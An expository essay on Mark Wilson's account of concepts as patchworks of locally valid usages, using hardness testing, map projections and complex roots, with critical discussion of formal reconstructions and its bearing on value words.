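# Patchwork Predicates: Mark Wilson's Account of Concepts and Its Bearing on Human Values

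## How words are usually thought to get their application

Hardness is, roughly, resistance to penetration. Someone who wants to know whether stiff rubber and a ceramic tile are equally hard might press a weight into them, scratch them, or strike them, and the results may disagree. The tile may resist a point that cuts the rubber but shatter under a blow that leaves the rubber undamaged. Each test gives useful results on the materials it suits, but none is obviously the measure of hardness itself. So there may be no single answer to which sample is harder, even though everybody knows what "hard" means.

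The American philosopher Mark Wilson built his account of concepts around cases like this. A predicate is a word or phrase used to describe things, such as "is hard" or "is wrong", and its extension is the set of things to which it correctly applies. Philosophers have usually supposed that a predicate that works properly stands for one property, and that this property determines its extension. Wilson thinks many predicates work differently. Speakers apply them by local methods, each reliable within a limited domain, which he calls a "patch", and the methods conflict when combined. Because speakers use the same word in every domain, they seem to be describing one property.

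Most of Wilson's cases come from physics and engineering. If words such as "happiness" and "wrong" have the same structure, anyone who hoped to derive one consistent ranking of all outcomes from how people use them would be relying on a unity that the words may not have. Wilson has not made this argument himself. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he says that he has deliberately avoided anything with a flavour of moral evaluation, partly because he wants to understand the benign cases in science first. He adds that philosophy's need for close attention to how words apply can arise just as well in law or everyday moral judgment.

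Wilson, a professor at the University of Pittsburgh, traces his interest in the subject to his first college physics course. The course opened with Newton's three laws and soon moved on to beads sliding along wires. He had a reasonable grasp of deductive logic, but he could not see how the new material followed from the old. He decided that some practical wisdom had to lie behind such an illogical procedure, and he has been trying to say what it is ever since. His thesis adviser, Hilary Putnam, suggested that the history of science is a good place to study how descriptive vocabularies change, because the record is so full. Brandom (2007) recalls in *Platforms, Patchworks, and Parking Garages* that Wilson has described himself as an ordinary-language philosopher whose ordinary language is classical physics.

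His main works develop the idea over some four decades. In the article "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), he questioned whether the past use of a predicate ties it to one definite property. "Theory Facades" (2004) introduced the term "facade" for a set of patches, joined only in part, that share a vocabulary and so look like one theory. *Wandering Significance* (2006), a book of more than 650 pages, has the fullest statement of the idea and most of the case studies. *Physics Avoidance* (2017) is about how scientists get reliable answers while leaving out most of the physics, which they could never compute in full. *Imitation of Rigor*, the latest of these books, turns to the history of his own discipline. Wilson summarises its argument in *The Rigor of Philosophy & the Complexity of the World*, saying that analytic philosophers inherited axiomatic presentation from nineteenth-century scientists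 but lost the close study of practice that had made it worth having.

### The classical picture

Wilson calls the usual view the classical picture of concepts. In a 2006 review of *Wandering Significance*, Whiting reconstructs it from remarks scattered through the book, roughly as follows. A child learns a stock of words, each with a content that stays much the same however much the child later learns about the world. Objects have their properties regardless of what anyone thinks about them. A predicate's content attaches it to one of these properties, and the predicate then applies to an object if and only if the object has that property. Wilson calls this attachment "classical gluing". Anyone who grasps the content knows what it would be for any object, anywhere, to have the property. On this view, it is the job of philosophers to clarify, through careful thought, contents that seem unclear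 at first.

On the usual account, content is both what a speaker grasps when she understands a word and what determines which things the word applies to. Brandom points out that philosophers have learned since the 1970s to distinguish the two, and some of the objections to Wilson depend on this distinction.

Psychologists use the similar name "classical theory" for the view that most concepts have the structure of a definition. De Benedetto (2021) warns in *Taming conceptual wanderings* that this is a different thesis. A philosopher could hold that "red" has no definition and still believe that a fixed content attaches it to a property.

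The central assumption of the classical picture, which Wilson calls semantic finality, is that a word's present meaning already settles all its future applications. In theory, one could cool liquid water so far below its freezing point that it turned into a very stiff, glassy substance without crystals. Wilson doubts that the everyday notion of ice settles whether this substance is ice, though either answer would be compatible with it. Someone who believes in semantic finality has to say that one answer was already correct before anybody had thought of the substance.

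One of Whiting's two replies on behalf of the classical picture is that a speaker's inability to decide shows only that she does not know the answer, since the content of "ice" may settle the matter without her being aware of it. This is right as a point of logic, so cases of puzzled speakers cannot by themselves refute semantic finality. But in the ice example the speaker may know everything relevant about the sample, including its structure and viscosity, so the missing fact would have to be about the word. We can then fairly ask what in the past use of "ice" could have fixed that fact.

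The other reply is that if speakers do start calling the glassy substance ice, either this accords with the word's old meaning, and the content has not changed, or it does not, and the word has acquired a new meaning. Whiting finds places where Wilson mentions this reply but none where he argues against it. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann offers a possible answer. He thought the expression "has the same meaning" was too blurred to sort such cases. He wondered, for instance, whether the word "time" changed its meaning when people first found ways to measure time, and concluded that no rules for the word were precise enough to settle the question. If he was right, the classical reply depends on a distinction that often cannot be drawn in the cases where the reply needs it.

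### Meaning as role in a theory

Many philosophers rejected the classical picture long before Wilson did. He has W. V. Quine and the later Wittgenstein chiefly in mind, and he thinks their and their followers' alternative is not much better. On this rival view, a word gets its meaning from its role in a whole theory or body of accepted claims, rather than from a tie to a property. That role consists of the inferences that lead to statements containing the word and the inferences that lead on from them. "Force," for example, means whatever plays the part that mechanics gives to force, alongside mass and acceleration. The rival view gives up semantic finality, because a word's meaning shifts when the theory does and nobody can foresee how the theory will change. Understanding also becomes a matter of degree, since a student grasps "force" only as far as she has mastered mechanics.

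Wilson accepts much of this. He calls his own position "pre-pragmatism" because he shares the pragmatists' doubts about fixed contents but does not follow them into what he calls "hazy holism". His complaint, in Brandom's account, is that words like "use", "practice" and "role" become incantations, which make it seem that someone has explained how a word works and discourage anyone from looking at the details. In the hardness puzzle, for example, even if "hard" gets its meaning from its role in everything people believe about materials, that does not explain why scratching suits ceramics and pressing suits rubber, or what goes wrong when somebody carries a result from one to the other.

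Wilson has a more specific complaint against Quine, whose views he otherwise considers close to his own. Quine treated the connections within a science as a matter of what logically follows from what. In Wilson's experience, as with the beads on wires, scientists advance through long chains of calculation that they patch together by trial and error, and they work out the logic afterwards, if at all. A philosopher who looks only at the finished deductive structure will miss the places where the use of a word changed.

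Wilson calls the underlying habit the "theory T syndrome", after philosophical discussions that begin "Let T and T′ be two theories" without specifying either theory. Brandom applies the label to the view that a concept's content is its inferential role in a theory, while De Benedetto applies it to both classical and anti-classical thinkers, since both try to fit every concept into one neat account. The wider reading better fits Wilson's own explanation in the Marshall interview, where he says that the very idea of a general theory of concepts is a mistake.

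None of this shows that holism is false, because a holist could accept all of Wilson's case studies and treat them as details that holism left unspecified. Wilson's complaint is about holism's usefulness, and it is fair if the aim is to understand why a given word behaves as it does.

### Is the classical picture anyone's view?

Brandom admires the book enormously, but he thinks Wilson describes the classical picture, which the book opposes, poorly. Wilson lists 44 theses of the picture in an appendix, and Brandom remarks that it would take another book to sort out who holds which versions of them and how people have taken them to be related. He says the picture as presented is "too monolithic" to serve as more than a rhetorical foil. He also objects that Wilson fails to separate theories that explain meaning by inference from theories that explain it by a word's place in a scientific theory.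 Brandom has a stake in this because his own philosophy explains meaning by inference.

Other readers have made related objections. Milkov (2010), in a review of *Wandering Significance*, argues that Wilson misreads his chosen model of classical thinking, Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Russell held there that people are fully acquainted with universals, the general properties that many things can share. He made this claim about knowledge to defend absolute truth, and Milkov denies that it commits him to full knowledge of concepts. Whiting argues that one can drop the idea that a child's early vocabulary stays fixed and keep the rest of the picture.

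These objections seem right, but they damage Wilson's history of philosophy more than his claims about words. They do mean that evidence against one part of the classical picture may leave the other parts intact. Someone could deny that speakers grasp a content that guides them in applying a predicate to new cases, and still hold that each predicate stands for one property, which fixes its extension whatever speakers know. This last claim matters most to the question of whether usage contains a single goal. People's inability to state what they mean by "wrong" would make the goal hard to find in practice, but there might be no such goal at all if the word did not stand for one property.

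### Vagueness, ambiguity, context-dependence and open texture

Philosophers already have names for several kinds of cases in which it is unclear whether a word applies, and a defender of the classical picture will ask whether the hardness puzzle is one of them.

A word is vague if it has borderline cases along a scale. If you remove grains from a heap one at a time, no single removal stops it from being a heap. People can usually reduce vagueness by agreeing on a cutoff. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, give the example of a group that decides to call a man tall if and only if his height is at least 1.835 metres.

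An ambiguous word has separate meanings, as "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money. A speaker removes the ambiguity by saying which one she means.

A context-dependent word has one meaning, but its extension also depends on the situation. Physicists since Einstein have used "simultaneous" in this way. Two events can be simultaneous in one frame of reference and not in another, so the question of whether they happened at the same time is incomplete until someone specifies the frame.

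Open texture, the least familiar of the four, is the possibility that unforeseen cases will arise which a concept's rules do not settle. Waismann introduced the term in *Verifiability* (1945, reprinted in 1968). He imagines checking that there is a cat in the room next door by seeing it, patting it and making it purr. If the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, he could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, and nothing in the established use of "cat" decides between them. His other example is gold, which seems to have an exact definition by its spectrum. If a substance passed every chemical test for gold but also emitted a new sort of radiation, chemists would have to modify their definition. Waismann admits that such things do not happen, but says that they might.

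On Shapiro and Roberts's more exact definition, a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P holds of *a*. Waismann contrasted this with vagueness. More accurate rules can remove vagueness, but nobody knows beforehand where open texture will leave a case undecided. Imocrante and Zanetti (2020) note in *Why Open Texture?* that he also called open texture something like the "possibility of vagueness", a phrase that has drawn criticism. Ben-Yami (2025) argues in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* that Waismann took the idea from Wittgenstein and made it less precise, partly because he did not properly separate what a word's use leaves undetermined from what speakers cannot find out. Whiting finds the same problem in Wilson.

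Putnam and Saul Kripke's theory of natural kinds poses a more substantial challenge. On their view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the usual samples, so scientists can discover whether the radiating substance is gold, and the word had a definite extension before they did. This preserves semantic finality for "gold" by separating the two jobs of content, because the metal's nature fixes the extension and speakers need not know that nature. But it works only if there is one nature for the word to pick out. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the metaphysics, but they observe that people classify things for many purposes besides scientific ones. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, though it makes more sense for a biologist to group them with oranges.

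The rubber and the tile do not fit any of these four descriptions well. Both are familiar objects, unlike Waismann's cat, and the established use of "hard" gives the speaker several ways to compare them, whereas open texture would leave the speaker with none. Drawing a sharper line on one scale, as with "tall", would not help, because "hard" has several scales. Nor is "hard" ambiguous like "bank", because its uses are related. Brandom makes the same point about "weight", whose different uses license some of the same inferences.

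Context-dependence comes closest to describing how "harder than" works, though Brandom counts it, along with ambiguity and vagueness, as a hopelessly crude tool for describing such concepts. On a context-dependent reading, "harder than" needs a test, as "simultaneous" needs a frame of reference, and the puzzle disappears once someone names the test. But Einstein's theory includes exact rules for converting the times of events from any frame to any other, whereas hardness tests are good for some materials and poor for others, and they shade into one another. As an engineer moves to more brittle samples, impact tests gradually become less suitable and scratch tests more so. Even if she knows which test is meant, she still has to work out where to stop trusting it, and how much of what she learned with it holds for materials that another test suits better.

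## Patches, facades and how they are joined

The engineer has to decide where to stop trusting a test and what to carry over from it, and Wilson builds both problems into his notion of a patch. In the most orderly summary of this notion, De Benedetto describes a patch as a small theory about a limited part of the world, with five components.

A sailor's chart on the Mercator projection can illustrate them. The vocabulary of a patch consists of names, predicates and relation words, plus some limited logic and mathematics. On the chart these include place names and expressions such as "north-west of". The domain is the physical facts that the vocabulary describes, here those about the coasts and seas on the chart. The local reasoning tools are the inferences that are valid within the domain. A sailor can draw a straight line between two ports, read off a single compass bearing, and reach the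 second port by keeping to it. The boundaries limit where and for what purposes anyone should use the patch. Nobody should compare areas on the chart, for example, because the Mercator projection enlarges everything far from the equator. Greenland looks about as big as Africa, which is about fourteen times larger. The translation principles are rules for what information may pass between the patch and others connected to it. A navigator may copy a ship's latitude and longitude from the chart to any other map, but not the length of its route in centimetres.

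The patches of a facade together cover one larger domain and do the job that philosophers usually give to a theory. When a single patch covers the whole domain adequately, Wilson calls the structure flat. Ordinary ideas about theories suit flat structures well, so he isn't committed to finding hidden joints in every word.

### The atlas and the globe

Wilson models a facade on an atlas whose sheets show the same terrain in different ways. In Brandom's examples, the Mercator projection is best for navigating with compass and sextant, the Hammer projection for judging relative areas, and the Goode projection for comparing shapes. None of these sheets is the basic one, because each distorts something that another shows better. Better cartography could not remove all distortion, because a theorem of Gauss implies that no flat map of any region of a sphere can keep all distances in proportion.

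A globe, though, can show the Earth's surface without distortion. All three projections depict the same sphere, exact formulas convert a position on one map to its position on any other, and a cartographer can say how much each map distorts. On De Benedetto's account, Wilson holds that no neutral standpoint exists for judging one map in a facade more truthful than another. This isn't true of maps of the Earth, so anyone who took the analogy at face value would expect a facade to have something undistorted behind it too.

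Wilson does think something underlies classical mechanics. He compares classical mechanics to a suit of armour welded together from stiff plates, whose arrangement seems arbitrary until one learns that it has to fit a quantum-mechanical knight. But nobody can compute the quantum description of even a cannonball in flight, and that description would not contain the word "hard". So the claim that no patch is basic is best read as a claim about the patches within a facade. An underlying description may well determine all the physical facts without supplying a single property that the patches' shared word stands for.

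Brandom notes another limit of the analogy. The sheets of an atlas are separate, but the patches of a word like "hard" meet at their edges, and a speaker can move gradually from one to the next. Most of the structures that interest Wilson arise at those edges.

### In what sense patches conflict

Suppose one engineer scratches the tile and the rubber and reports that the tile is harder, while another strikes them and reports that the rubber is harder. If H₁ is "harder than" as the first engineer uses it and H₂ is "harder than" as the second uses it, the reports are H₁(tile, rubber) and H₂(rubber, tile). Both can be true, just as a woman can be taller than her brother but lighter. They contradict each other only if someone treats H₁ and H₂ as the same relation and assumes, as usual, that two things cannot each be harder than the other.

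The claims made within each patch have a model, that is, an interpretation on which all of them are true. Patches are mutually inconsistent in that their pooled claims have no model in which the shared word keeps one interpretation throughout. *Patches, Patchworks, and Epsilon Terms* (De Benedetto and La Rosa 2024) requires consistency only within single patches, so the postulates of different patches may be incompatible. On this view, nothing in nature is contradictory, and a speaker who stays within one patch does not contradict themselves.

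The conflict may appear only when three or more claims are taken together. The physicist Heinrich Hertz, whose 1894 study of mechanics Wilson treats as a model of philosophical diagnosis, thought that words such as "force" had gathered "more relations than can be completely reconciled with one another". For example, any two of x = y, y = z and x ≠ z can hold together, but all three cannot. Someone who compared the uses of a word two at a time might therefore miss the conflict.

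Boundaries prevent contradictions by limiting each claim to its own patch. A verdict reached by scratching doesn't apply to materials unsuited to that test. Translation principles let some information pass between patches, often in a changed form. The first engineer's result can be restated outside her patch as "the tile resists scratching better than the rubber", which contradicts nothing her colleague found.

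In the interview with Marshall, Wilson describes a case where people have made these principles explicit. Engineers simulate a rock with a network of submodels, each of which covers the rock's behaviour at one scale. They adjust words such as "pressure" to the behaviour that dominates at each scale, and repeated cross-checks between the submodels correct their errors. The engineers need additional vocabulary to relate data at different scales. Applied mathematicians call these comparisons between scales homogenizations. For instance, if a microscopic piece of granite recrystallizes, the engineers have to work out the large-scale result, which is that the rock turns into gneiss, rather than carry the description of the crystals over unchanged.

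Nobody has written down the principles for everyday words, and speakers presumably keep their patches apart by habit, which can fail. Novick and Haueis (2021), in *Conceptual Patchworks and Conceptual Housekeeping*, ask why scientists tolerate this risk of equivocation when they could give each patch its own term, and at what point a patchwork becomes too complex to keep. Haueis (2021), in *A Generalized Patchwork Approach to Scientific Concepts*, defends keeping the shared word if three conditions hold: the techniques for applying it give reliable results, each domain is homogeneous, and the properties the word picks out matter for describing, classifying or explaining the things it applies to. A researcher can check these conditions one patch at a time, so she could find that they all hold and still wonder why the patches belong to one concept.

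### Overlaps and boundary layers

Where two patches overlap, a speaker can properly use the methods of both. Brandom's example is a sample of intermediate hardness. Someone who starts from brittle materials and extends the methods that suit them may judge the sample differently from someone who starts from malleable ones. This is path-dependence, in which the verdict depends on the established use one starts from. Since both sets of methods are appropriate, there may be no further fact about which verdict is right.

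Other patches have a gap between them. The engineer Ludwig Prandtl divided the flow of a fluid past a wing or through a pipe into regions. Fluid right at the surface is stationary, and fluid further away flows freely. Neither region's equations hold in the thin boundary layer between them. An engineer who needs more accuracy can treat the layer as a third patch with its own description, but the behaviour at that patch's edges remains undescribed. Until somebody works out a description of the layer, a speaker has no answer there, rather than the two she gets where patches overlap.

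### Once round zero

Neighbouring patches can also agree wherever they meet and still not combine into a single rule. Wilson's mathematical model for this is the square root. Every number except zero has two square roots; for example, 1 and −1 both give 1 when squared. For positive numbers, people get a single answer by always choosing the positive root, but this convention does not extend smoothly to complex numbers.

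A complex number has the form a + bi, where i² = −1, and corresponds to a point on a plane, a units along and b units up. Multiplying two complex numbers multiplies their distances from zero and adds their angles, measured anticlockwise from the positive horizontal axis. To find a square root, one therefore takes the root of the distance and halves the angle. On the circle of radius 1 around zero the distance stays at 1, so only the angle matters. Someone who starts at z = 1, chooses the root 1, and walks once round the circle while adjusting the root in small steps gets these values:

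| Angle walked | z | Root reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 90° | i | (1 + i)/√2 |
| 180° | −1 | i |
| 270° | −i | (−1 + i)/√2 |
| 360° | 1 | −1 |

Every root in the table is correct, and a small step along the circle changes the root only slightly. Yet the walker returns to z = 1 with the root −1. A second lap would change the root back to 1. If she had gone clockwise from the start, she would have reached z = −1 with the root −i instead of i, so the root at z = −1 depends on her path.

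No other rule would avoid this. Suppose that a continuous rule f assigns one root to each point on the circle, and that f(1) = 1. The two roots of any point on the circle are opposite each other, a distance of 2 apart, so a continuous rule can never switch from one to the other. It must follow the halved angle all the way round, which gives f(1) = −1, a contradiction. Starting with f(1) = −1 fails in the same way. But there is a continuous root within any small region of the plane that excludes zero. One can cover the circle with such regions and choose the roots so that those on each region match those on the next, but the roots on the last region will then not match those on the first.

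Mathematicians can deal with this in two ways. They can draw a boundary, usually along the negative horizontal axis, and forbid crossing it. One continuous rule then covers the rest of the plane, and the root jumps from i to −i across the boundary. Or they can follow Bernhard Riemann and replace the plane with a surface that Brandom, after Wilson, compares to a parking garage with two levels. One lap takes the driver up the ramp to the other level, and a second lap returns her to where she started. For the natural logarithm, the surface has infinitely many levels.

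On the garage, the square root is an ordinary function with one value at each place, which gives a defender of the classical picture some support. Perhaps "hard" also has a definite extension once one specifies the method as well as the sample, just as the root has a definite value once one specifies the level. But the levels of the garage come from an exact law. Functions like the square root have what Wilson calls stiffness, meaning that their values in one small region determine their values along any path where they can be continued. There is no comparable law for extending "hard" from steel to rubber, so an engineer's starting point need not determine how she ends up applying the word.

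### Borders that block inferences

The roots of complex numbers also account for a facade in which the word keeps its reference and only the permitted inferences change. In 1850 the physicist George Gabriel Stokes found an efficient way to approximate the Airy function far from zero. The function helps to explain the extra fringes that sometimes accompany a rainbow. Freiberger (2021) explains in *Stokes' phenomenon* that the approximation puzzled Stokes because it had two quite different forms. For positive numbers it contains one exponential term, which shrinks rapidly, while for negative numbers it is a sine wave, which is a sum of two exponentials. The Airy function itself has no such break, and Stokes wanted to know where the other exponential came from.

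The approximation becomes infinite at zero, so Stokes went round zero through the complex plane. Apart from some slowly changing factors, the two exponentials are e⁻ˢ and eˢ, where s = ⅔z^(3/2). At distance r from zero and angle θ, the size of e⁻ˢ is the exponential of −⅔r^(3/2) cos(3θ/2), and the size of eˢ is the reciprocal of that. At 0° only e⁻ˢ is present, and it is tiny. It grows with θ and is largest at 120°, where eˢ would be smallest. Stokes reasoned that eˢ could enter there, where it is least noticeable. At 180° the two terms are the same size and combine into the sine wave. At 240° one of them drops out again.

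These jumps are unavoidable. The Airy function returns to its original value after z goes once around zero, but the roots of z in the approximation do not, so something else in the approximation has to change along the way to compensate.

A physicist who kept using the one-term formula past the border at 120° would at first make an error too small to notice. By the time she reached the negative axis, the missing term would be as large as the one she had kept. An inference may therefore pass checks just beyond a boundary and still fail badly further on.

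Wilson calls a facade of this kind a Stokes facade. In his optical example, a predicate about the intensity of light refers to the same attribute in every patch, but the ways of reasoning about it change at the borders. In an uneven facade, the predicate refers to different attributes in different patches, as "force" does when physicists extend it to viscous fluids. The extreme case is a ghost property, where the predicate refers to a different attribute in every patch, and Wilson's main example is hardness.

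This difference matters for value words. If "wrong" had the structure of a Stokes facade, people would judge wrongness by different methods in different settings but still be talking about one property, and that property could fix the word's extension as the classical picture requires. Showing that "wrong" has no single referent would therefore take evidence of an uneven facade or a ghost property, not just evidence that people's methods vary.

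### De Benedetto's formal version

De Benedetto tries to make these distinctions precise using structuralism, a programme in the philosophy of science that began with Joseph Sneed. Structuralists treat a theory as a collection of mathematical structures, and they call its smallest unit a theory-element. The models of a theory-element are the structures that satisfy its laws, and its intended applications are the situations scientists want it to cover. For Newtonian particle mechanics, these situations include the solar system, the pendulum and the projectile.

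De Benedetto matches each part of a patch to part of a theory-element. The domain becomes the set of models, and the boundaries become the intended applications. The vocabulary becomes the set of potential models, which are structures of the right type to be tested against the laws, whether or not they satisfy them. Constraints between applications represent local reasoning tools, and links to other theory-elements represent translation principles.

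Structuralists usually arrange theory-elements in a hierarchy. One element specializes another only if all its models are also models of the other, and the same inclusion holds for constraints, links and intended applications. In a typical case, every structure that satisfies the law for a frictional force must also satisfy Newton's second law. Such a hierarchy cannot represent an uneven facade, because anything that counts as a force in the special element already counts as one in the general element.

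De Benedetto therefore introduces weak specialization. Ordinary specialization of an element T by T′ requires every model of T′ to be a model of T, while weak specialization requires only that they share at least one model. He relaxes the conditions on constraints and links in the same way. The two elements must still have the same potential models, and the intended applications of T′ must lie within those of T.

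He can then define the main kinds of facade. In an uneven facade, two directly linked elements interpret a word by sets of functions, and neither set includes the other. In a Stokes facade, two linked elements have the same models, but neither set of constraints includes the other. A ghost property requires that every two elements interpret the word differently and that no model belong to all the elements. For example, if numbers stand for models, any two of the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} share a model, but no model belongs to all three.

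The condition for ghost properties is slightly too weak. Two models may interpret "hard" the same way but differ over something else, so elements with no model in common could still share an interpretation of "hard". De Benedetto would need to require that the interpretations themselves have nothing in common.

A more basic problem is that weak specialization, the relation that holds the net of elements together, is not transitive. He defines the net as a partially ordered set, so if C weakly specializes B and B weakly specializes A, then C must weakly specialize A. Let the models of A, B and C be {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, and let all the other conditions hold. Then C weakly specializes B because they share 3, and B weakly specializes A because they share 2, but C does not weakly specialize A because they share no models.

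A partial order must also be antisymmetric, which means that the relation cannot hold in both directions between two different elements. A and B violate this too. De Benedetto sees that antisymmetry fails and welcomes this, because he wants to allow loops of patches in which none is more fundamental than the rest. (These loops are unrelated to cyclic rankings of outcomes.) He still uses the term "poset", and he does not discuss transitivity, though he does remark that only direct neighbours need to be compatible.

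The mistake is easy to correct, since his definitions of the various facades don't use the ordering. He could call the net a set of elements with a relation on it. Forcing transitivity by counting every chain of links as a link would be worse, because {1,2} and {3,4} would then count as compatible. The failure of transitivity suits Wilson's account, in which a word's use may change by small steps, each preserving something, until the latest use has nothing in common with the earliest.

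De Benedetto's treatment of boundaries causes more trouble. Each step of weak specialization requires the intended applications of one element to lie within those of the other, so all the elements in a loop must have exactly the same intended applications. Two patches whose ranges only partly overlap, as those of scratching and pressing do, cannot be directly linked in either direction. Connecting them indirectly would require adding an element for the materials that both tests suit and linking it to each patch. De Benedetto acknowledges that his account keeps a hierarchy of intended applications, but the ranges of Wilson's overlapping patches form no such hierarchy.

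There is also a gap between De Benedetto's models, which contain only functions and relations, and the physical attributes Wilson talks about. To connect the two, De Benedetto assumes that different attributes never have the same mathematical representation. This is doubtful because physicists use the same equation for a weight on a spring and for the charge in an electrical circuit. For viscous fluids, he doesn't derive a difference in the force functions from the equations, but infers it from Wilson's claim that the referent is different. His framework can be used to record that a word has changed its referent, but only after someone has established this by other means.

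### Patchworks and Carnap's theoretical terms

De Benedetto and La Rosa examine how patchworks affect the logical empiricist Rudolf Carnap's account of scientific language. Carnap wanted to separate the part of a theory that depends on how the world is from the part that only fixes the meanings of words. This was difficult for theoretical terms such as "force" and "gene", which nobody can define in observational vocabulary because they get their meaning from the laws that contain them.

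Suppose a theory's laws about two such terms, t and t′, amount to φ(t, t′). Carnap replaced the terms with variables to get ∃x∃x′ φ(x, x′), which states that some things or other are related as the laws require. This sentence, called the Ramsey sentence after Frank Ramsey, has the same observational consequences as the original laws, so Carnap took it to express their empirical content. He then added a conditional, now called the Carnap sentence, which states that if the Ramsey sentence is true, so is φ(t, t′). The conditional only specifies how to understand the terms. Finally, he defined the terms explicitly with David Hilbert's epsilon operator. The expression εx φ(x) denotes some object that satisfies φ if there is one, and an arbitrary object otherwise.

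De Benedetto and La Rosa apply this to a toy patchwork of three patches. Two of them agree on the interpretation of t but disagree on t′, as the Newtonian and viscous-fluid patches might agree on "weight" and disagree on "force". If one pools the laws of all three and replaces the terms with variables, each variable has to satisfy every patch at once, and there may be nothing that does. If nothing does, the Ramsey sentence is false, the Carnap sentence is trivially true because its antecedent is false, and the epsilon definitions pick arbitrary objects. No contradiction follows, but the account then gives no information about the theory. De Benedetto and La Rosa say that a patchwork "might" trivialize Carnap's account because this happens only if the pooled laws cannot be satisfied together.

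Their repair gives each patch its own variables and adds the relations between patches. For the toy case the new Ramsey sentence is:

∃x₁x₁′x₂x₂′x₃x₃′ (φ₁(x₁, x₁′) ∧ φ₂(x₂, x₂′) ∧ φ₃(x₃, x₃′) ∧ x₁ = x₂ ∧ x₁′ ≠ x₂′)

The last two clauses specify that the first two patches agree on t and disagree on t′. Without them, the three patches would be unrelated theories. The new Carnap sentence has a weaker consequent, which requires only that the laws of at least one patch be true of t and t′. Under the epsilon definitions, each term denotes one of the objects that the patches assign to it. De Benedetto and La Rosa prove that their account reduces to Carnap's when all the patches agree on every term. They also keep classical logic, whereas Holger Andreas uses a paraconsistent semantics for patchworks, in which a contradiction does not entail everything.

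Their result counts against Wilson's claim in *Wandering Significance* that the loose ties between predicates and the world are enough to defeat the distinction between analytic truths, which hold by virtue of meaning, and synthetic ones. If the repair works, a patchwork does not by itself defeat that distinction.

The repair is flawed because its definitions assign referents to t and t′ separately, so the two referents may come from different patches. Suppose the first patch requires t = 1 and t′ = 1, the second t = 1 and t′ = 2, and the third t = 3 and t′ = 3. The definitions then allow t = 3 and t′ = 2, a combination that does not satisfy the laws of any patch and makes the new Carnap sentence false. One could avoid this by choosing a patch first and taking both referents from it.

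Even with that correction, each term would denote only one of its candidates, and the laws of the other patches could be false of it. An engineer working on viscous fluids could not rely on "force" to mean what her own equations require. De Benedetto and La Rosa avoid marking the word with the patch in which it occurs, because that would remove the ambiguity they want to represent. They also take as given which patches there are and which of them interpret a term in the same way, whereas Wilson regards finding that out as most of the work.

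## Hardness: many tests under one word

Identifying the patches of "hard" requires some knowledge of what each test does to a sample. For a long time even the people who ran the tests were unsure what they were measuring. In 1925 L. B. Tuckerman of the US National Bureau of Standards noted that people saw hardness as "a hazily conceived conglomeration" of more or less related properties. A 1942 manual covered tests based on penetration, scratching, rebound, ease of machining, and magnetic and electrical properties. Hutchings (2009), in *The contributions of David Tabor to the science of indentation hardness*, describes how one group of these tests acquired a theory.

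### What each test does to a sample

The Mohs scale ranks ten minerals from talc, at 1, to diamond, at 10. A mineral ranks above those it can scratch, so the numbers give only an order. A scratching point makes a groove by permanently deforming the surface, and also cracks pieces away. *Toward demystifying the Mohs Hardness Scale* models this mixture of fracture and permanent, or plastic, deformation, and remarks that schools teach the scale without a persuasive explanation of why one mineral outranks the next. Scratching suits minerals and ceramics because a blow may shatter them before it leaves a measurable dent.

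Abrasion tests are closely related to scratch tests. The American standards body ASTM published its *Standard Test Method for Measuring Abrasion Using the Dry Sand/Rubber Wheel Apparatus* (2004) for materials that have to withstand grit. A rubber wheel rubs dry sand against the sample, and the result is the volume of material lost, in cubic millimetres. Wear depends on the size, shape and hardness of the grains and on how strongly and how often they touch the surface, so the standard fixes these conditions. According to the scope statement listed by the American National Standards Institute, the test is meant to rank materials reproducibly only under a specified set of conditions.

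In 1900 the technical manager of a Swedish ironworks, Johan August Brinell, introduced the modern indentation test. The operator presses a hard ball of diameter D into a metal surface with a load W, removes the load, and measures the diameter d of the dent. The Brinell number is the load divided by the curved area of the dent:

HB = 2W / (πD²(1 − √(1 − (d/D)²)))

If a load of 3,000 kilograms-force on a 10 mm ball leaves a dent 4 mm wide, the Brinell number, which is the load divided by the curved area of the dent, is about 229. In 1908 Meyer proposed dividing the load by the area of the flat circle at the mouth of the dent instead, which gives about 239 for the same dent.

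The Vickers test uses a diamond pyramid, which can indent metals too hard for a steel ball and leaves a dent of the same shape at every depth. Rockwell testers measure the depth directly, so their operators need less skill. On the Rockwell C scale, used for heat-treated steels, a diamond cone presses on the metal with a small preload, then the load is raised to 150 kilograms-force and lowered back to the preload. The hardness number is 100 minus one point for every 0.002 mm of added depth that remains. All these tests suit metals, which flow under the indenter without cracking and keep the dent afterwards. The tests need only a small flat surface and do little damage, so a factory can check the heat treatment of every part it makes.

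Rubber springs back and may keep no dent, so technicians test it with a durometer, which measures how far a spring-loaded pin sinks in while it is pressed against the rubber. The reading depends mainly on Young's modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists elastic deformation, meaning deformation that disappears when the load is removed.

In a rebound test, a hammer falls from a fixed height and the operator reads how high it bounces. Polymer Service Merseburg's *Mobile Hardness Measurement* describes the Shore scleroscope, which works this way, and other portable devices. Such devices are useful for parts too large to bring to a bench. The surface's elastic recovery supplies the energy for the bounce, so the reading depends on both how easily the sample dents and how stiff it is.

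### The property behind the indentation tests

Manufacturers trusted the Brinell test for half a century without agreeing on what it measured. Brinell had found that a steel's tensile strength, the greatest pull it can bear per unit of area, was about 0.346 times its hardness number. Engineers confirmed the rule, but as late as 1934 a leading textbook called the reason for it "somewhat obscure".

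Hutchings credits the physicist David Tabor with explaining this in 1948. Metal under an indenter cannot flow freely because the surrounding metal holds it in. Theorists had calculated that the pressure must therefore reach about three times the yield stress, the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently when simply pulled or squeezed. A metal that does not harden as it deforms has a tensile strength close to its yield stress, so its tensile strength should be about a third of its hardness. In the example above, a third of 239 is about 80 kilograms-force per square millimetre, and Brinell's rule gives 79.

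Most metals harden as they deform, so making the dent hardens them further. Tabor proposed that a ball test measures a metal's strength after a typical strain of 0.2d/D, where d is the diameter of the dent and D is the diameter of the ball. He found that the Vickers pyramid produces a strain of about 8%. A 4 mm dent from a 10 mm ball also gives 8%, which explains why the two tests nearly agree for a dent of that size.

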